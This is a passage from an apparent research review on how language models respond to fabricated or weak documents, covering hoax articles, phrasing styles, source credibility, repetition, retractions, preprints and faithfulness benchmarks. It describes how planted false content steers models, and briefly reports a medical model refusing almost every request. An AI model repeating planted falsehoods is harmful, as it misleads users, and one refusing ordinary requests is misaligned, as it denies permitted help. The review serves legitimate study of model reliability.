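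One of the more elaborate systems, a rebuilt version of the AIA Forecaster, did have a component that looked critically at sources. Ten agents each make a forecast, and a supervisor model reviews them. With the fabricated article in the input, the supervisor flagged in 29% of runs that the event rested on a single news report or was missing from other coverage. But the system's rules let the supervisor replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident in its own forecast, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor overruled the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the fabricated article.

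## Does the way a document is written change how far a model believes it?

Pradhan and Goley concluded that models respond to register, but their evidence came from short messages in a workplace chat. Web pages and papers have many more features that could make a claim seem trustworthy, such as references, technical vocabulary and a neutral tone. If these features alone make models more likely to believe a claim, the clinical prose of the bixonimania preprints may have increased belief in the hoax more than the jokes reduced it. Testing this requires changing the writing while keeping the claim the same, which some of the best-known studies only partly do.

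### Two web pages that disagree

Much of the later work builds on ConflictingQA, a dataset that Wan and colleagues made from contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Google searches supplied real web pages on both sides. After filtering, the set for Meta's Llama 2 contained 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. The model read one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", then had to choose an answer.

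A paragraph's win-rate is the share of these contests in which the model gives that paragraph's answer. Each paragraph faces at least five opponents and meets each of them twice, once in first place and once in second, because the order can affect the choice. With *n* opponents, the win-rate is

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i + b_i)$$

where *a*ᵢ is 1 if the paragraph beats opponent *i* when it comes first and 0 if it loses, and *b*ᵢ is the same for when it comes second. A paragraph that won seven of its ten contests would have a win-rate of 70%.

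Wan and colleagues first looked for features that correlated with a high win-rate. Reading difficulty and vocabulary variety made no difference. In every model except GPT-4, the best predictor was how closely the paragraph's vector matched the question's, which is much the same score that search systems use to decide whether to retrieve the paragraph.

They then had an early Claude model edit the "yes" paragraphs, and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, adding information, or rewriting the text in objective or technical language had no effect or lowered the win-rate. Edits that tied the text more closely to the question raised the win-rate substantially, even though one of them only added an opening sentence that said the text was about the question and then repeated the question, which is not evidence for either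 answer.

Hoaxes about invented words have an advantage in retrieval. Even a badly written page about bixonimania matches a question about bixonimania better than any page on conjunctivitis could.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models overlook features that people find important, but they did not ask people to choose between these paragraphs. They compared the models with people in earlier studies, who had rated the credibility of websites directly. When the researchers asked the models for similar ratings, from 1 to 5, the scores had little relation to the win-rates, so the models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was poorly predicted whether it changed their answers.

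It is also unclear whether the models should have given the added references any weight. A language model wrote the references, and the paper doesn't mention it searching for real research, so many were probably invented. A reader who couldn't check them would have been right to ignore them.

The prompt also limits the result, because it instructed the models to use only the information in the text. Wan and colleagues wanted to exclude whatever the models already believed about aspartame, and many real assistants are given a similar instruction. But the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using what they knew about good and bad evidence. *MillStone* (2025), a later test of how open-minded models are, did not use ConflictingQA because the prompts might strongly bias the answers.

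*MillStone* also cites a result that seems to conflict with Wan's. Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding statistics and quotations to a page greatly improved its position in AI-powered search results. The two findings are compatible because Aggarwal's team measured how prominently a page featured in a long answer, while Wan's measured which side the answer took. Statistics could give a page more space in an answer without determining the answer's conclusion.

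### One false claim in several styles

The models tested on ConflictingQA date from 2023. The closest test on somewhat newer models is in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used a Llama 3 model to write passages that contradicted known facts, then to rewrite each one in six styles: an encyclopaedia entry, a news report, a scientific reference, a blog post, technical language and confident language. The test used only questions that a model could answer correctly without any documents, so every false passage contradicted the answer the model gave without documents.

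Their main measure is the share of answers in which the model kept to what it knew:

$$M = \frac{R_c}{R_c + R_m}$$

Here *R*꜀ is the rate of correct answers and *R*ₘ is the rate of answers taken from the false passage. On questions about a single fact, *M* was below 20% for every model when the false passage was the only document. This means that when a model gave either the correct answer or the passage's answer, it gave the passage's answer more than 80% of the time. Belief in the passage was already so high that no writing style could have raised it much further.

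The styles still differed in how much they misled the models. On single-fact questions, encyclopaedia entries and scientific references misled them most. On questions that combined two facts, such as where the director of a film was born, news reports and confident language misled them most. The charts' adjusted scale makes the order of the styles easier to see, but it makes the size of the differences hard to judge.

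Part of the effect may again be relevance. The longest run of words that a passage shared with the question averaged about 3.5 words in the formal styles and 2.7 to 2.8 in the narrative ones. Peng and colleagues treat this as support for their finding that formal misinformation is more misleading, but it could equally mean that formality itself mattered little. The results for two-fact questions are harder to explain this way, because the narrative passages misled the models more even though the formal ones again shared more words with the questions. Something else must have contributed, though it may only be that some rewrites stated the false answer more plainly than others.

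Templates avoid that problem, because they keep the statement almost fixed. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts, replaced the answer in each with a false one, and expressed the result in 19 ways. They put each sentence before a pair of yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. A model counted as persuaded only if it got both wrong. These are the phrasings that ranked significantly above or below average across 16 open models:

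| Phrasing | Example | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" | Higher |
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France" | Higher |
| Formal | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" | Higher |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook…" | Higher |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France" | Higher |
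| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the goddamn truth that…" | Higher |
| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Lower |
| Weak claim | "The capital of France might be London" | Lower |
| Someone's belief | "My brother believes…" | Lower |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany…" | Lower |

Some of this is sensible. "Might be" is a weaker claim than "is", and a brother's belief is poor evidence about capitals. A model that answers "London" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may just be going along with the premise without believing anything false, and the same could be true of the commands.

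The results for formal sentences and appeals to authority fit the idea that models defer to authoritative language, but the results for baby talk don't. A simpler explanation is that the models followed sentences that presented the claim as settled and resisted those that left it open. Du and colleagues report the statistical significance of each ranking, but not how many more answers one phrasing changed than another. Their models were also fairly small, with at most 30 billion parameters, and the larger Llama and Gemma models followed false statements less often than the smaller ones. The models were also given single sentences from a user, which are very different from a retrieved paper.

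In both of these studies the claims were false, so a model that believed them was always wrong. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, also looked at bad reasons for a right answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with different kinds of support. In one version, the support contained the right answer but attributed it to a guess or a vague memory. GPT-4o's results on 200 questions were:

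| Support | Correct answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 92.5% |
| The dataset's own explanation | 91.5% | 98.6% |
| Right answer from a guess or vague memory | 88.0% | 90.2% |

An answer presented as somebody's guess improved GPT-4o's answers almost as much as one with a proper explanation. The model's stated confidence was slightly lower with the guess than with no support at all, which would be reasonable, but the difference was not statistically significant across all the tests. GPT-4o may have recognised some right answers once it saw them, which it could not do with a false claim. Even so, openly labelling an answer as a guess did little to stop the model from using it.

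Both models stated more confidence when Kim and colleagues gave them stronger support, such as a more detailed version, but they weren't always more accurate. With more detailed support, they were correct less often, perhaps because the extra material made the answer harder to find.

### Discharge notes and Reddit posts

The most widely reported result on style comes from a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, in which Omar and colleagues reported how often models accept false medical claims in different kinds of text. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that the study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports nine leading models and more than a million prompts, perhaps because it describes only part of the study.

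The false claims came in three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes into which physicians had inserted one piece of bad advice, 140 health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical cases that physicians had written for the test. In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that models given a neutral request accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes and 8.9% of the Reddit posts. The average over all three kinds of text was about 32%.

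Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the wording of a claim matters more to these models than whether it is correct. Much of the coverage agreed, including Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Science-Based Medicine went further and described the Reddit posts as containing "the same false claims" in casual language. The 37-percentage-point gap would be strong evidence that style affects what models believe if the claims were in fact the same.

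But the notes and the Reddit posts made different claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, which describes the design most fully, explains that physicians picked the myths from more than 760 existing posts and made up the advice in the notes separately. The notes advised patients to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, or to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests. The Reddit myths included one about rectal garlic. Advice about citrus fruit sounds like something a hospital might say, and someone without medical training could easily accept it from any source. Models have probably also seen many rebuttals of widespread myths in training, while nobody had reason to rebut advice that two physicians had just invented.

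Let *A*(*s*, *c*) be the rate at which models accept claims *c* in style *s*, and let *N* be the advice inserted into the notes and *R* the Reddit myths. The measured gap then has two parts:

$$A(\text{note}, N) - A(\text{forum}, R) = \big[A(\text{note}, N) - A(\text{forum}, N)\big] + \big[A(\text{forum}, N) - A(\text{forum}, R)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of style, and the second is the difference between the claims. Separating them requires *A*(forum, *N*), the acceptance rate for the cold-milk advice and the rest if they had appeared in Reddit posts. None of the published accounts gives this rate. If it were 40%, style would account for about 6 of the 37 points; if it were 15%, about 31.

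The short clinical cases suggest that style is not the whole explanation. Physicians wrote these cases, which also concerned patients and treatments, but the models seldom accepted the false claims in them. This comparison isn't clean either, because the false claims in the cases differed from those in the notes. The cases were also short, whereas a discharge note surrounds one bad recommendation with a lot of accurate detail. Models may have accepted the bad advice in the notes partly because everything around it was true, in which case the context would matter more than the clinical style.

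Science-Based Medicine gives an example of the neutral prompt, which asked the model to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contained anything medically incorrect. The 46.1% were therefore errors the models missed when asked to check for them. A doctor who asked only for a summary of the note could expect the false advice to get through at least as often. The study doesn't show that models recognised bad advice and repeated it because it was well written.

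### Appeals to popularity and authority

Omar and colleagues also presented each claim with ten kinds of faulty argument. This part of the study is better evidence about persuasion, because the claim stayed the same. Adding that many people supported the statement cut acceptance from 32% to about 12%. Most of the other arguments also lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. Only two raised the overall rate. An endorsement from a senior clinician raised it to 35%, and a warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences raised it to 34%.

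The drop after an appeal to popularity is surprising if models simply absorb whatever their input contains. One likely reason is that the models also had to report whether the text contained a logical fallacy. "Many people support this" is a textbook fallacy, so they may have spotted it and then judged the medical claim more harshly. The effect could be smaller in ordinary use, where nobody asks about fallacies.

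Three percentage points is a small effect for a doctor's endorsement, and some increase is reasonable because senior clinicians are usually right about medicine. The wording of the question also changed. In the published example, the neutral prompt's question was whether the recommendation contained anything incorrect, while the endorsed prompt's was whether the statement was correct. A model with a slight tendency to answer "yes" would appear more credulous with the endorsed prompt even if the endorsement had no effect.

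The small effect also makes it less likely that authority explains most of the gap between discharge notes and Reddit. In terms of odds, the endorsement multiplied acceptance by

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.32/0.68} \approx 1.14$$

while the same calculation for discharge notes against Reddit posts gives about 8.8. It remains possible that clinical style works better than an explicit endorsement precisely because it doesn't look like an argument. Models may have learned to distrust a sentence that insists on a doctor's authority, but not the ordinary prose of a hospital record.

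### Differences between models

Acceptance rates varied widely around the 32% average. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B accepted about 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged more than 45%, and those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. Size did not fully determine the rate, however, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the lowest of any model that gave usable answers. A medical model called MediPhi scored 0%, but only because it refused almost every request.

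Models with extra medical training generally did worse than general-purpose ones, but the accounts of the study don't establish why. Many medical models are small, which could be enough to explain the difference, but training on clinical text might also teach a model to treat such text as reliable.

GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and newer models have replaced most of the others. Several of the models tested were also small even when they were new, so the 46.1% is not a reliable estimate of a current assistant's error rate. The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that the kind of text and the kind of claim can together make a large difference. Only a test that put identical claims into both kinds of text could show how much of that difference is due to style.

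### Irrelevant equations and neuroscience

Technical language can also sway people. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an added remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the logic. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, and their ratings rose most for the bad ones. Students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience responded in much the same way, but experts did not.

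In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts. He had added a sentence to one of them with an equation from an unrelated paper. The equation made no sense there, but readers tended to rate that abstract more highly. The exceptions were people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

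These experiments measured how good an explanation or a piece of research seemed, not whether its conclusion was accepted, so they can't show whether people or models are more gullible. They do weaken the idea that careful human readers are never swayed by a document's style. In one respect, the models in Pradhan and Goley's test did better than Eriksson's readers, because jargon from the wrong discipline gave the analyst almost no extra influence.

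In both human studies, the people fooled were mostly those without the training to see that the addition was irrelevant. But a lack of knowledge does not explain why Claude Opus 4.5 trusted the analyst with the impossible confidence interval.

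## Do models discount preprints, retracted papers and weak sources?

A document's source can be a reason to doubt it even when the text is flawless. Students in Hovland and Weiss's study found an article much less persuasive when it was attributed to *Pravda* than when it was attributed to Oppenheimer. Language models also respond to the kind of source behind a claim, in a fairly sensible way, but repetition easily disrupts this response. Researchers know much less about how models respond to publication status, such as a preprint label or a retraction notice.

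### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues made 7,440 pairs of conflicting records about 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities. The records in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Each record was a plain table, so writing style couldn't affect the result. The sources, also fictional, were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. An invented newspaper has no reputation in the training data, so a model can respond only to the kind of source it is. Thirteen open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters), ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, then chose between the two values in each pair.

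The study's measure, source preference, is the change in an answer's probability when the prompt names the sources:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Here *A* is the value in the first table. Suppose a model with no information about sources gives one birth date a probability of 55% and the other 45%. The prompt attributes the first date to a civil registry and the second to a social media user, and the probability of the first date rises to 75%. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 20 percentage points. Subtracting the original 55% removes the effect of any other reason the model had for favouring that date. Many of the models also favoured a table because of its position, first or second, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

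All 13 models favoured a record with a source over one marked "No source available". When both records had sources, the overall ranking put government first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users close together at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models placed both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The circulation preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers.

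Academic titles had only a weak effect, although people find sources with them more credible. This seems reasonable, since having a doctorate doesn't make someone more likely to know a stranger's date of birth. But for a question about a person, the government source was typically a civil registry, which should have birth dates on record. The preference for government sources may therefore be partly a preference for relevant expertise, and it might be weaker when an agency comments on something outside its area of responsibility.

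Schuster and colleagues also asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them records to choose between. Each model made 15 comparisons, for 195 cases in total. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its actual choices, but stronger. In 38, it was significantly in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B tended to follow younger people's records but called older people more credible. Developers who want to know which sources a model will follow therefore have to test its answers, because its stated preferences are wrong about a fifth of the time.

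The study made the two claims in each pair equally plausible, so it measures the effect of source credibility and not how models respond to absurd claims. It can't show whether a model would accept a government agency's recommendation to put glue on pizza, or whether it would favor an anonymous user's correction over the agency's advice. The ranking also matters only when sources disagree, so it doesn't help in a data void, where no stronger source contradicts the weak one.

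The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", the ranking held for 11 of the 13 models, but most seldom used the new option. OLMo 2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2%, even when the prompt named no sources and gave no reason to prefer either record.

### The same post twice

Schuster and colleagues then paired a government agency's claim with a conflicting one from social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways. The second column shows the average change in the models' source preference for each version, compared with a single post from one user.

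| Presentation of the social media claim | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

The models evidently responded to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people supported it. Some shift in the first version is reasonable, because two users who agree are better evidence than one. But the second version names just as many users and had little effect, while the third adds no new user and moved the models almost as far as the first. In both versions with a repeated table, all 13 models ended up favouring the social media claim over the government's.

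People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate to someone who has seen it before. Retrieval systems can repeat a statement in the prompt because overlapping chunks of one page contain the same sentence, or because websites copy one another, as they did with the April Fools' story about Cwmbran's roundabouts. Telling models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition on models, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

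One clinical trial can produce several papers, which makes repetition in medical research less obvious. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate studies. One topic was erenumab, a migraine drug. The model first read the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The candidates for a second paper were a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of ARISE, an independent trial. On this and two similar topics, GPT-5.5 picked out the independent trial in all 30 attempts. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it marked the second report from the same trial as independent support in all 15 attempts.

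The model could identify a fact about its sources without using it, as with the track records in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, and a rule for using the fact helped. On each of two further topics, GPT-5.5 made the error in four of five attempts, but in none when told to group papers by trial. It still gave credit to independent trials. However, the tests covered only five topics, and repeated attempts on the same input show only that the answers are stable.

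Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the repetition effect by training, using two copies of the small model Gemma 3 4B. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, learns to minimise

$$L = 0.2\, D\big(T(U)\,\|\,S(U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(T(U)\,\|\,S(R)\big)$$

where *U* is a prompt without repetition, *R* is the same prompt with one table repeated, and *T* and *S* are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original model's. The second, which has four times the weight, pushes the student to answer a repetitive prompt as the teacher would answer it without the repetition.

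The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users. These are the results for the trained model, with a prompt that also told it to consider credibility:

| Contest | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | Effect of repetition | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Government against no source | Preference for government | 29.6 | 21.5 |
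| Government against social media | Effect of repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Government against social media | Preference for government | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first contest, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The improvement carried over to kinds of source that the student had not seen in training. But the repeated tables were exact copies, and the researchers point out that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their setting. Websites that spread a false story usually reword it, and the study doesn't show whether the training would help with that. The student also learns the teacher's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

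### Retractions in a model's memory

A retraction should count for much more than the kind of source. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had attracted a lot of public attention, and their journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up. GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%.

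This tests what the models learned in training, because an abstract stored before a retraction looks the same afterwards. A model can recognise the paper as retracted only if it learned about the retraction and connects it with the title. All three models recognised the same 14 papers, whereas chance would have produced less than one such match, so they had learned about some retractions. But their explanations were usually wrong, even when detailed. Many of the wrong answers noted only that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were checking the abstract for a notice instead of using what they had learned.

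The models rarely claimed that a sound paper had been retracted. Given titles and abstracts from eight journals, they did so in 28 of nearly 49,000 answers, or about 0.06%. Even so, a model's statement that a paper has been retracted is weak evidence, because retractions are rare. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), which proposes scoring AI research systems on how they handle retractions, estimates that about 0.2% of the papers cited by a system that searches broadly would be retracted. If the models recognised 15% of those, roughly the average in Thelwall's test, only about a third of their claims of retraction would be correct.

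A model also can't make up for a missing retraction notice by looking for mistakes. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published papers contained "clear errors" in their methods, they answered yes for 58% to almost 100% of the papers, depending on the journal and the model. An assistant that discarded every paper flagged this way would discard most papers.

### Checks online

An assistant with a search tool doesn't need to remember a retraction, because it can look it up in journals and public databases, but it may not do so. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical, between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether the journal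 had retracted it and why. They left the word "retracted" out of the titles in their questions.

ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 papers. Three research tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not achieve this for any paper. In the overviews and article lists, which were requested without mentioning retraction, the tools presented between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on databases that miss recent retractions. If so, a curated collection can be worse than the open web in this respect, because it still supplies retracted papers.

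The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer out of five counted as a failure for the whole paper, and "heavily criticized" did not count as saying that a paper was retracted. The scoring of the overviews was also lenient, because a tool that never found the retracted paper got the same credit as one that found it and left it out. The companies have since replaced most of these versions.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked about 93 retracted papers on stem cells, with questions such as which study had reached a particular conclusion. The correct answer was the retracted paper, so using it was a mistake only if the model didn't add a warning. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and recognised 46 retractions. Grok 3 used 69 and recognised 32. DeepSeek-V3 used almost none, but only because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.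 None of the models called any of 20 sound papers retracted. The study doesn't separate what the models learned in training from what they found online, but it shows that they often warned about retractions without being asked, and nearly as often failed to warn.

Some of these failures may occur because the request doesn't mention retraction. In an earlier experiment by Thelwall's group, summarised in *Dead Science Walking*, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion. None of the reports mentioned a retraction or any other concern about reliability. A careful reviewer asked to rate a paper's quality should check whether it has been retracted, even without being told to. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking each cited paper against a public list of retractions after the model has written its answer, which would work whether or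 not the model had checked.

### A retraction notice in the prompt

Nobody appears to have published the simplest experiment, which is to give a model both a paper and its retraction notice and measure how much the notice influences the answer.

Thelwall accidentally came close to testing whether models discount papers marked as retracted. Three papers in the set that was meant to be sound had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models received the full text, they called these papers retracted in eight out of nine answers, and DeepSeek made the one mistake. Models can therefore usually identify an explicit notice, but this doesn't show that the notice would change an answer about the paper's subject.

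Experiments with logic puzzles suggest that models respond when a prompt withdraws evidence, but sometimes overreact. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose whichever candidate had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. After the models chose candidate B, who had priority, the next message withdrew that priority and repeated the question. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, they kept B only 46.7% of the time.

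A model could score high on switching simply by ruling out B after the withdrawal, which would give it 100% when the answer should change and 0% when it should stay the same. Park and colleagues found written reasoning that did appear to exclude B this way. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% score to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding 8.6 percentage points on this task among five of the models and about 3 points on average over four tasks. The pattern did not hold on a task about tracking events in a story, where the models were slightly better at keeping an answer than at changing it.

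It would be a similar mistake to reject a research finding because one study of it has been retracted, even though other studies support it. Retraction doesn't always mean that the finding was wrong. One of Labenbacher's 15 papers was a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the journal retracted because of problems with how some participants were assigned to diets. The journal published a reanalysis at the same time, with broadly similar results. An assistant should stop citing the original, but it shouldn't tell users that the diet has lost its supporting evidence.

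### Preprints against journals

There is even less evidence about preprints. Again, no study seems to have measured how often a model changes its answer when the same abstract is labelled as an unreviewed preprint instead of a peer-reviewed article, so the effect of this cue is largely unknown. The nearest evidence concerns websites and journals.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels or research papers and selected results. To compare sources fairly, they matched items that met the same requirements and showed them at the same positions in the list. A source's score is how many percentage points more often a model would select its items than those of an average source. These are some of the scores for research papers:

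| Source | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (conference papers on language technology) | +16 | +47 |
| arXiv (preprints) | +16 | +34 |
| ScienceDirect (mostly journal articles) | −1 | +18 |
| Medium (blog posts) | −26 | −5 |
| Reddit (forum posts) | −38 | −21 |

Every model scored arXiv, a preprint server, higher than ScienceDirect, a large collection of journals. This is evidence against models automatically discounting preprints, but it doesn't test the effect of labeling a paper as a preprint. Many arXiv papers have also passed peer review elsewhere, so being on arXiv doesn't mean a paper is unreviewed. The other prominent sources in the results suggest that many of the searches were about computing, where posting on arXiv is normal. A medical preprint server might score much lower.

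The models responded partly to the source itself. When Song and colleagues swapped the displayed sources of two papers and left the titles and text alone, the same papers did 9 to 21 points better under a favoured source than under a disfavoured one, depending on the model. Across all three kinds of search, the source could also outweigh the content. When the model chose only one of two items, and the item from the favoured source met one requirement fewer, it typically chose that worse item 68% of the time. When the worse item came from the disfavoured source, the model chose it 2% of the time.

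Models also distinguish between journals and take the subject into account. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different journals and conferences to equivalent papers. The models chose the paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% when it was computer vision. They also consistently favoured venues with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a venue's recent articles. Telling the models to disregard their preferences had little effect. Responding to reputation in this way is sensible, but it lets a hoaxer gain influence easily by claiming a famous journal's name.

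### When a preprint deserves full weight

Discounting preprints is not always right. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), a study of preprints in computing, notes, though, that many researchers still regard peer review as the gold standard and hesitate to cite work without it. Errors in a preprint can spread before any reviewer sees them, which matters most when the press reports the findings or people act on them. An assistant that gives medical advice has good reason to be cautious too.

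In a fast-moving field, however, the reviewed literature can be out of date. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured how old language models were when evaluations of them were published. The median age was 218 days for preprints and 504.5 days for journal articles. Peer review accounts for only part of the gap, since the models in journal articles were already a median of 299 days old when the journals received the manuscripts. An assistant that ignored preprints would describe models that their developers had already replaced. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey, included preprints for this reason. It applied its own quality checks, kept three of the 78 preprints it identified, and marked them so that readers could tell them apart from reviewed papers.

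The label can also be out of date or incomplete. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, uses "preprint" to mean only that acceptance by a journal or conference could not be confirmed, and notes that peer review does not replace independent replication. In the bixonimania case, ranking documents by publication status would have put the *Cureus* article above the April preprint, although only the preprint contained an admission that the disease was fictional.

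A better rule would take into account how long a preprint has gone unpublished. Suppose that journals publish a share *s* of sound preprints within a given time, and a share *u* of unsound ones. If a preprint is still unpublished after that time, the odds that it is sound should change by a factor of

$$\frac{1-s}{1-u}$$

On the day a preprint appears, both shares are zero and the factor is 1, so the lack of a journal's name is no reason to doubt it more than any other new manuscript. If journals publish 70% of sound preprints and 40% of unsound ones within two years, the factor for a preprint still unpublished by then is 0.5. In a field where researchers often don't submit their preprints to journals, the shares might be 30% and 20%, and the factor would be about 0.88. *Enabling Inclusive Systematic Reviews* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that a given preprint will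 eventually reach a journal, so that reviewers can include it with a confidence score. The model predicts publication rather than truth, but it accounts for differences between preprints, which a single label doesn't.

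## Does training models to follow their documents make them credulous?

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the documents the model received, whether or not they are true. Most developers want more faithfulness, because documents supply facts that a model's training left out. In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), GPT-4o correctly answered 8.8% of questions about news from March 2024 from memory and 97.1% with the right article in its input. Across all six subjects tested, including drug doses and Olympic records, a correct document raised its accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1%.

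Researchers in this area mostly complain that models follow documents too little. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) blame ordinary training, which doesn't specifically reward a model for using the supplied text over memorized knowledge. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested small models on passages with altered facts. They found that the main kind of error was relying on memorized knowledge instead of the passage, at rates of 13.6% and 16.4% on two datasets.

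The obvious remedy, rewarding models for siding with the document, also rewards them when the document is absurd. A model might therefore learn to stop objecting, and could repeat a hoax because its developers had trained it to follow documents.

### Full marks for magnetic wood

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of faithfulness to false text. For each of about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model being tested to use only the information in the text, and its answer counts as correct if it gives the false option.

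GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly when given no text. When given the invented evidence, it gave the false answer 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues treat this low rate as a serious lack of faithfulness to the text. Someone worried about assistants repeating advice to put glue on pizza could take it as good news, because GPT-4o avoided the false answer about half the time despite being told to use only the text provided.

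Most of the benchmark doesn't reward credulity. In about 2,400 of its 4,900 items, the text lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In another 1,500, two documents disagree and the model should report a conflict. However, telling models to look for conflicts lowered their accuracy on ordinary documents that had none, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

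The false-science questions are a reasonable test of whether a model can reason from false premises. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes them and gives credit for following a text that contradicts common sense, which is an odd way to measure safety. DataRobot, which sells software for building AI agents, has a similar check that is designed to count a true answer as a hallucination if it is missing from the supplied passage. That makes sense for an assistant that answers from a company's refund policy, where a plausible guess from memory could be expensive, but less sense for one that reads the open web.

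A higher score on such tests can mean that a model has become more credulous. The method in *FaithfulRAG* has a model write down what it learned in training, compare this with the document and reason about the differences. This raised a small Mistral model's score on FaithEval from 61.9% to 81.7%. The model had scored 6.3% without any document, so these were evidently the false-science questions, and the improvement means that it gave the false answer to another fifth of them.

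A model could also reply that the passage calls wood magnetic but that this is untrue. This answer would be faithful to the passage without endorsing it. The scoring method would accept the answer, since it checks only whether the false option appears, but the prompt discourages such replies by asking for "the exact answer".

### Amritsar, Illinois

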